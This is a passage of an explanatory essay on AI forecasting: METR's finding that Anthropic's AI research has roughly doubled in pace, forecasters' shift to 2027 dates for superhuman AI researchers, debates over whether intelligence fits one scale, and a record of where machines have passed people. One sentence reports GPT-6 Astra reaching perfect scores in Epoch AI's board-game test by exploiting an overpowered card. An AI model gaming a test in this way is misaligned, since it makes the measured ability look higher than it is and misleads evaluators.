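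After weighing all their methods, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027 for the Automated Coder, Brendan Halstead gave January 2029, and Eli Lifland gave January 2030. These dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows yearly growth rising from about 15 points to 29.

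Other defensible ways of analysing the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The public models are weaker evidence than the unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. METR's confidence came mostly from evidence that readers can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic said it could help competitors.

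*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a problem for forecasts based on compute. If Anthropic's effective compute used to grow 10.7-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for the industry, then 15 points corresponded to about a tenfold increase in effective compute. At the same ratio, 29 points a year would mean that effective compute is growing about 90-fold a year, up from 10.7-fold, with nearly all of the increase coming from better algorithms.

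Cotra, who had no part in the assessment, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much research labour would have to increase to double the overall pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so researchers would have to find them two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which brings the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

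Karthik Tadepalli gave more of the credit to computing. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he used a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if a company's experiment compute stays the same, but only twice the labour if that compute also doubles. Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers had become much faster would buy more computing for their experiments, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this extra computing is counted. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this argument, because experiments are a separate use of computing. But Tadepalli inferred the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

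### Why the forecasts moved to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, roughly what METR's 80% share implies. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of reaching that speed by November 2026 had been less than 4%. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

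They reached these dates in several ways. The simplest, extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line, gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending the speedups that staff report gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does gives late 2027. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is slower than in most of those futures.

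The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from one company. The filtered model is also weak because its forecasts come from a small set of runs that its makers had considered very unlikely, and they could not determine why the model had been wrong. If the error was in how it modeled AI's effect on the speed of research, the surviving runs may have the right pace in November 2026 for the wrong reasons, and their later dates would not be very reliable.

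The forecasts also depend on the loop continuing to strengthen. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson agreed that full automation of AI research now looked closer, but was less sure that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A doubled pace is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop faster researchers almost immediately. A shortage could still stop them later, especially if many of the best algorithms show their advantages only in larger training runs.

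## Whether intelligence can be put on one scale

METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index each describe an AI model with one number. To get a date for human-level AI from such a number, a forecaster has to know where people fall on the same scale. People may have no single position on it if a model is far better than they are at mathematics and far worse at housework.

### The linear picture

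Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use the term "linear model of intelligence" for the usual assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent on a single line. Their main example is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose well-known figure runs from a mouse to Einstein and on to machines. Bostrom describes AI that starts far below a "human baseline", reaches rough parity with it, later equals all of humanity combined, and finally far exceeds it. Kurzweil's chart puts insect, mouse, human and humanity in the same order, but its vertical axis measures computing power.

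Under the linear model, levels of intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, however fast intelligence grows. Someone who predicts exponential growth still needs the model, because an exponential curve must have a quantity on its vertical axis. The model also allows a machine to reach the human level without resembling a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where hikers may take different paths but all pass the three-quarter mark. They object that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

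Bostrom acknowledged that abilities are uneven, writing that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators beat people at arithmetic. He treated these as narrow skills and used the scale for general intelligence, so the dispute is about whether general intelligence is a quantity at all.

### Kelly's objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, that intelligence does not have a single dimension. If it did, he wrote, we should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, squirrels and gorillas from least to most intelligent, and he knew of no evidence for any such order. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at most other things. Kelly saw every mind as a bundle of separate abilities, and the human mind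 as one specialised type among many possible ones. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

Neuron counts predict some differences between species, so there is more order among them than Kelly claimed. But people chose which animal behaviours to count as intelligent, and a list based on what squirrels do well might include others.

Kelly also predicted that AIs would beat people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better", because engineers can't optimise every property of a machine at once. He pointed out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outdo a person at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This prediction doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions, and it is compatible with "smarter than humans" having a clear meaning.

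When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that it improves by levels, though he didn't say how to measure a level. He said each new level takes an exponential increase in computation and complexity, so exponential growth in computing adds levels at a steady rate. Even on his account, a machine with a thousand times the computing power isn't a thousand times as intelligent.

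### Why the weights are arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. To turn this into one number, someone has to divide cognition into types of task, score the system on each, decide how much each type counts, and combine the results. They argue that there is no uniquely correct way to do this. One reasonable method might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one could give a very different result.

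Using humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem. People find language easy and abstract logic hard, and they have a small working memory, so a standard that emphasises what they do well will rank them highly. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling, but nobody uses them as the benchmark. The human standard also shifts. Many people regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it.

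Here is a small example with invented scores out of 100:

| | Mathematics | Writing | Handling objects | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 70 | 10 | 57 | 68 |
| System B | 50 | 60 | 80 | 63 | 59 |

B is ahead with equal weights, and A is ahead with the other weights. If handling objects has weight w and the other two domains share the rest equally, A scores 80 − 70w and B scores 55 + 25w, and the two are equal when w is about 0.26. If B is a typical person, A has passed human level only for people who give handling objects less than about 26% of the weight, so two forecasters could agree on every score and still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived.

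The units cause a similar problem. Ten points in mathematics needn't represent the same amount of ability as ten points in handling objects, and a harder mathematics test would change all the differences between scores.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities in some domains, subhuman ones in others, and occasional errors that few people would make. If so, one bizarre mistake is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions are weak evidence that people lack it. An excellent IQ test score is also weak evidence of broad ability. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, but this doesn't establish that they can do everything an average person can.

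### Being better in every domain

Now add a system C that scores 95, 75 and 85. It beats B by 45 points in mathematics, 15 in writing and 5 in handling objects, so its lead in the weighted average is

45 × w₁ + 15 × w₂ + 5 × w₃

which is positive for any positive weights. C also beats A in every domain. Changing the units of a test can't reverse this, provided that better performance still gets a higher score. Neither can replacing the average with another formula, provided that a higher score in any domain raises the total.

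If B is better than A in even one domain, someone can rank B higher by putting nearly all the weight on that domain. Everyone must therefore accept the same ranking of two systems only if one is at least as good as the other in every domain and better in at least one. Mathematicians call this dominance.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition is close to dominance and doesn't require a single scale. The word "virtually" allows a few exceptions, but these matter little unless the domains involved have very large weights. If a machine leads by 30 points in every domain but one and trails by 30 there, it falls behind overall only if that domain has more than half the weight.

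*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes this argument with baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of them, so it is meaningful to call them better centre fielders. The reply leaves open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow even if it does.

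A reader objected that we know which skills make up centre field but don't know which make up intelligence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a mathematical version of this objection. It proves that if the list of domains includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates any other. The proof constructs an environment in which, once the two agents first choose different actions, the supposedly worse one receives rewards forever and the other receives nothing.

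So a claim of dominance needs a limited list of domains, which someone has to choose. Choosing the list requires much less agreement than choosing weights. People who disagree about how much mathematics matters compared with persuasion can still agree that both belong on the list, and nobody would include an environment designed to punish one particular agent.

Kelly's remaining prediction is that no machine will be better than people at everything. If machines do become better at everything, they will pass people gradually, in one dimension after another, according to the Princeton reply. A forecaster would then need a separate date for each domain, and machines would be better at everything only on the last of those dates. Some purposes don't require a single machine, because an employer could use one system for accounts and another for driving.

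### The "no free lunch" argument

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepted that superintelligence can be defined but argued that nobody can build it. In a 2017 essay that he later updated for The Intrinsic Perspective, he compared it to an organism fitter than every existing species in that species' own environment. It would have to withstand more heat than deep-sea vent bacteria, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution has produced nothing like it, because adapting to one environment usually makes an organism worse suited to others.

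Hoel took the name of his argument from the "no free lunch" theorems of Wolpert and Macready. The theorems show that if an algorithm does better than others on one class of problems, it must do worse on another. But they give equal weight to all possible problems, including ones without any pattern to learn. Averaged over all of these, a person does no better than random guessing. Hoel recognised this limitation and relied on a looser principle, that improving a brain or network for some tasks handicaps it for others. He cited experiments in which no simple game-playing program did well across a whole set of computer games.

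A reader answered that people are better than lizards at solving a huge variety of problems. A system must trade one ability for another only if it is already as good as its resources allow, and humans may be very far from that limit. Similarly, machines can go much faster than people even though nothing can travel faster than light.

The reader's answer seems logically right to me, and computing power strengthens it. Abilities trade off against each other when resources are fixed, but developers can add resources. A data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain. Even if specialised programs beat any general one, as Hoel expected, a general program could still be better than people at everything.

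Hoel later acknowledged that single systems had become good at many tasks, and said he expected AI to match humans in general ability within his lifetime. He still thought true superintelligence was impossible. The argument does give a reason to expect uneven progress, because developers with limited budgets have to choose which abilities to improve.

### A formula for every environment

The most ambitious attempt at a single scale is a formula by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a weighted average over all the environments that a computer could simulate:

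Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. It can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess.
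- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular idealised computer, called the reference machine.
- Σ means that the results for all environments are added up.

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. It scores lower than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards.

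This puts every possible agent on one line without using humans as the standard. But nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. The weights are also debatable. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, because they want a test that rewards agents, on average, for using it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification because a preference for simple explanations doesn't obviously mean that success in simple environments should count for more.

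*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, under these weights, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex. A realistic simulation of a laboratory or a company would take far more than 100 bits, so the abilities that matter most to a forecaster would barely affect the score.

The score also depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for reasonable machines. But each environment's weight is 2^−K, so a 10-bit difference in K changes the weight about a thousandfold.

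Leike and Hutter showed that an agent's intelligence score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. In one example, the first action determines everything: one choice brings the maximum reward forever, and any other brings nothing. They construct a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent that chooses the right first action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. On a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible score. The theoretical agent that scores highest on one machine can score close to the lowest on another.

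Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The choice of machine is therefore still arbitrary in the way Chilson and Schwitzgebel complained about. Scores based on any reasonable machine would probably put a person above a thermostat. But whether a person scores above a language model could depend on the machine chosen, because each is better at some things.

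### The general factor in people

Psychologists have a practical reason to measure intelligence on one scale, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman observed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explains it.

The usual way to measure this pattern is to find the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If n tests all correlate with one another at r, its share of the variation is

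(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

A single factor explains only 8% of the variance in scores on 12 unrelated tests, but 50% if every pair of tests correlates at 0.45. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60% as the typical range for people. When psychologists design sets of tests independently, the general factors from those sets correlate above 0.95 with each other. The general factor also helps predict education, job performance and health.

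When abilities are correlated across people, most sensible weightings rank those people in nearly the same order, so the choice of weights matters much less. This is the best practical answer to the problem of arbitrary weights.

Test scores could correlate even if g is not a single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test might draw on many small abilities, and that scores would correlate because different tests draw on some of the same ones. Others suggest that abilities help one another develop, as reading helps someone learn history. Krakauer distinguishes the well-established correlation from the still-disputed claim that one mental capacity causes it.

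A general factor also describes only the differences within the group tested. Researchers have found one in mice, but it ranks mice against other mice and doesn't measure how far a mouse is below a person.

### One main component in AI models

AI models show the same pattern more strongly. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed the 96 entries on a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores on all twelve of its tests. Some entries were the same model with different reasoning settings. The tests correlated at 0.79 on average, and the first component captured 79% of the variation. Two other studies also found one dominant factor: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and an older study by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns (2026) describes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

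| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation in one component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% |

The share of the variation in scores that one component captures depends on the tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured only about half the variation in the data behind Epoch's index, which includes tests of vision, computer use and a factory-building game. The analysis also used estimates for many missing scores.

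The common factor partly reflects the passage of time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so analyzing several years of models together makes scores on all the tests correlate. The same would happen if psychologists tested six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds together. When Krakauer subtracted the time trend, the common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. In a three-factor version of the analysis, removing the effect of date cut the main factor's share of what the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop.

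Even when test scores share a strong common factor, the ranking of two models can depend on how the tests are weighted. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and every pair of Zhu's twelve tests correlates at 0.79. By my calculation, one of two randomly chosen models would then beat the other on all twelve tests about 40% of the time, compared with about one time in 2,000 if the tests were unrelated. In the other 60% or so of pairs, each model would win at least one test, so some choice of weights would reverse their order.

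### What the second component captures

In Krakauer's data the second component, which accounts for 7% of the variation, separates school arithmetic and short programming problems from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Epoch AI's second component separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because a colleague of the author immediately recognised it as a measure of how much a model resembles Anthropic's Claude.

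Neither result is statistically strong. Epoch AI's second component is borderline, and Krakauer's is no larger than chance could produce. The number of factors also varies with the method. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025).

Zhu therefore also tested prediction, by hiding the scores on one benchmark at a time and estimating them from the others. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement reversed with a different family of statistical methods, but those methods were less accurate overall. One number seems to capture most of the differences between these models but leave out a little useful information.

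Krakauer also reports evidence of trade-offs, which would support Kelly and Hoel, but subtracting the main component from the scores produces most of this effect. After the subtraction, most of the correlations between tests became negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. The main component weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of around −0.25, whether or not there is a trade-off between the abilities.

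His evidence that models are becoming more specialised is that the main component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Each group contained only seven models, so the decline could easily be due to chance.

### Why the factor may not extend to people or mice

Krakauer gives several reasons why AI models aren't like a random sample of people. Developers train them on much of the same text, build each one to improve on its predecessors, and work to raise scores on well-known tests. Any of these could make scores rise together even if no single ability underlies them. The general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data also correlated with model size, at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Maimon and colleagues call the analogy between testing models and testing people mathematical rather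 than cognitive.

Two minds don't fit on one scale if each passes a test the other fails. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a system scores above 50% on a test exactly when its ability is greater than the test's difficulty. Suppose one test is finding buried acorns and another is long division. A squirrel passes the acorn test and fails division, so division must be harder. A calculator does the reverse, so the acorn test must be harder. Both can't be true, so no choice of abilities and difficulties fits the results.

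Comparing the models on a leaderboard seldom produces such a clear contradiction, because the same tasks tend to be easy for all of them. Comparing people with models can produce one, as comparing GPT-3 with a mouse did on essays and foraging. If people are added to the index, their score therefore depends on which tests its makers included. People would rank much lower on a set of written tests than on one that included housework.

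Models' scores on different tasks rise together, and the reason affects what a forecaster can expect from more computing. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce much the same leaderboards. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want many abilities and developers pay to train each of them.

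Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be to give models tasks unlike anything in their training and see whether the scores still follow the general factor. That is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the training included.

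In a deep world, more computing should eventually make AI better than people even in domains that developers neglect. In a contingent world, abilities that nobody pays to develop could stay below the human level however much computing is available, so forecasters also have to predict what developers will choose to train.

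## Where AI has passed humans and where it has not

If there is no common scale for comparing people and machines, a forecaster has to predict a separate date for each ability. Machines have been passing people in one ability after another since the 1940s, at dates that are decades apart.

### From arithmetic to Go

| Ability | Human mark | Year machines passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Professional human calculators | 1940s |
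| Draughts (checkers) | World champion | 1994 |
| Chess | World champion | 1997 |
| Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories | One trained volunteer | 2015 |
| Go | Top-ranked player | 2017 |

Some of these dates are less solid than they look. The draughts program Chinook won the 1994 title because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness after six draws. The human error rate for labelling photographs came from Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student, who practised on 500 pictures before labelling 1,500. The right label was missing from his five guesses for each picture 5.1% of the time, while a less practised volunteer missed 12%. Microsoft's network reached an error rate of 3.57% in 2015, but many of the categories were dog breeds, which most people have no reason to learn.

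AI Impacts has measured how long machines took to cross the range of human skill at several tasks:

| Task | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | about 40 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | at least 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | about 21 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert to expert | about 10 |
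| Sorting photographs | Untrained to trained volunteer | about 3 |

The bottom two rows cover only part of the human range, so they don't show that machines crossed the whole range faster there. In the games, machines took decades to cross it. Bostrom's figure of the mouse and Einstein suggests a much quicker crossing, because it puts the least and most intelligent people almost side by side. A forecast of "human-level chess" could have come true in the late 1950s or not until the 1990s, depending on which human was the standard.

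More recent crossings may be faster because developers add computing power faster. The ten-million-fold growth in search that Moravec described for chess programs is seven orders of magnitude, spread over 41 years, or about 1.5-fold a year. If some other ability has an equally wide human range, and its developers increase their computing fivefold a year, the crossing takes

7 ÷ log₁₀ 5 ≈ 10 years

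Epoch AI's figures imply that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate crossing the human range takes about seven years. Nobody has measured how wide that range is for most abilities, so these numbers only illustrate how the same distance can take 41 years to cross in one period and under ten in another. Even when crossings are faster, they don't all happen at the same time, since AI starts crossing the range much later for some abilities than for others.

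### Mathematics, code and ciphers in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). In November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude solved a third by proving the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

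Alpöge guided much of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began with an easier version of the mathematics, then moved the search to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. On November 20, he released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) explains that the proof came with a four-page note instead of a paper. Mathematicians could therefore be confident that the hypothesis was true before they had a readable explanation of why.

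Three months earlier, this had looked like a clear limit of AI. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt on the hypothesis. Claude did raise the share of the relevant points, called zeros, proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", which was a fair description of the August result but did not predict what happened in November.

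AI also did well that autumn on ciphers that had defeated amateurs and historians. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, 2026) reported that the engineer Carter Church took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

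In software, the gain from AI is mainly in speed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. The lead engineer estimated that this would once have taken a whole team a year or two (*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex, 2026).

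Good programmers now report that models are better than they are at parts of programming. George Hotz, who writes as geohot and founded the AI software project tinygrad, gave all the leading models the first week's assignment from a university course. Only GPT-6.2 Astra passed every hidden test, and its program was a third as long as those of three rivals. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), he concludes that Astra often writes a small block of code better than he would, and that Google's Gemini 4 Neon is the first model to beat him at writing the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. A few model generations earlier, he had expected progress to level off, a view he now calls "dumb". This is one programmer's judgement, but he has no obvious reason to overstate the models' ability relative to his own.

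### Where people are still ahead

The same models do worse at ordinary office work. In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own workplace, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, concluded that AI could "not yet" automate the organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. Epoch is a small organisation judging work by its own standards, so other employers might be easier to please.

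In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. This is compatible with METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, because a tool can double a team's pace without being able to replace its members.

**Learning from practice** was one of AI's clearest weaknesses until very recently. Epoch AI tests models on part of Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. A single playthrough of that part takes an experienced person two to four hours, and mastering it can take dozens. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little sign that models learned from repeated play, as they did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert humans.

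By October GPT-6 Astra was getting perfect scores on more than half its attempts. It had found one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. The leading models now play better than the median human on average and occasionally match top players. The test was meant to measure improvement, though, and a model can start out strong without learning anything. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, by almost as much as people do. So a forecaster can no longer cite this game as proof that models don't learn on the job, although ten playthroughs of one board game are much less experience than a year in a new profession.

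**Unfamiliar games.** In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. The best score was 0.37%. The scoring makes the gap look larger than it is, because it squares a model's efficiency. Suppose a person finishes a level in 20 actions and a model takes 200. The model's efficiency is a tenth, and its score is

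(20 ÷ 200)² = 1%

The human standard is also high. According to The Decoder, it is set by the second-best of ten first-time players, and someone who needs twice as many actions as that player scores 25%. The models in that test are several generations old, and models have since improved quickly at other games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game has much harder settings, so this is still far from champion level. The March scores are therefore weak evidence about what models can do in December.

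**Simple questions.** SimpleBench has over 200 everyday puzzles and trick questions, such as how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored about half as well as people. More recently, Claude Fable scored 81.9%, against 83.7% for a group of nine people, and the SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model. With only nine people in the comparison, a two-point difference is weak evidence about whether people are still ahead.

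Getting easy questions right every time is harder. In November Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether a model still answers a simple question correctly when someone repeats it or changes it slightly. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) reports that top models still make mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time will answer ten such questions without an error only about 60% of the time.

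**Physical dexterity.** Recent evidence is thinnest for dexterity, because fewer people test robots than chatbots. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained simulated robots to do 50 household chores, with partial credit for finishing some of the steps. The winning entry scored 26%. That result is a year old, and robots may have improved a lot since. The low score shows that clumsy motors weren't the only obstacle, since simulated robots have no real motors.

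### Moravec's flooded landscape

In 1998 Moravec illustrated this uneven record by imagining human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared growing computer performance to water flooding this landscape. The water had covered the lowlands half a century earlier and by 1998 had reached the foothills. At that rate, it would cover the peaks within another half century.

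The heights reflect how well people use their brains for each task. Moravec estimated that a person doing general calculation carries out less than one instruction a second, while the whole brain is capable of 10¹⁴, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). On those figures, people use less than a hundred-trillionth of their brain's power for arithmetic, so even the first electronic computers could beat them. In chess, Deep Blue's chips were equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that the champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply that fraction of his brainpower to the game.

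If this worked generally, a forecaster could calculate a date for each ability:

computing needed = brain's computing × efficiency with which people use it for the task

But chess turned out to be a poor example. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament at grandmaster strength. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue had examined about 200 million. Deep Blue therefore needed its speed largely because of how its program worked. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* adds that later versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, combine brute-force search with neural networks that supply something closer to judgement. As programs improved, the amount of computing needed to match Kasparov fell by orders of magnitude.

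The more famous version of the idea is Moravec's paradox. In 1988, Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's shorter version, "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard only because people are not very good at it.

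This explains the oldest and newest entries in the record fairly well: computers mastered arithmetic first, and housework is still unfinished. The middle of the record fits less well. Several of Moravec's peaks were at least partly under water before the foothills were:

- **Sight.** Networks passed a trained volunteer at sorting photographs in 2015, two years before machines beat the top-ranked Go player.
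- **Locomotion.** In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich had a four-legged robot climb a mountain trail in 31 minutes, four minutes less than the estimate for human hikers.
- **Social interaction.** In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted by text with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes and then chose which was human. They chose the model 73% of the time.

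Moravec placed theorem proving beside chess, but its history is longer than his picture suggests. Programs proved textbook theorems in the 1950s but did not solve the famous open problems until 2026. "Theorem proving" covers several abilities that differ greatly in difficulty, and "social interaction" and "locomotion" surely do too. Chatting for five minutes is much easier than managing a team, and climbing a trail, unlike some other kinds of locomotion, doesn't require hands.

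### Training data and answers a computer can check

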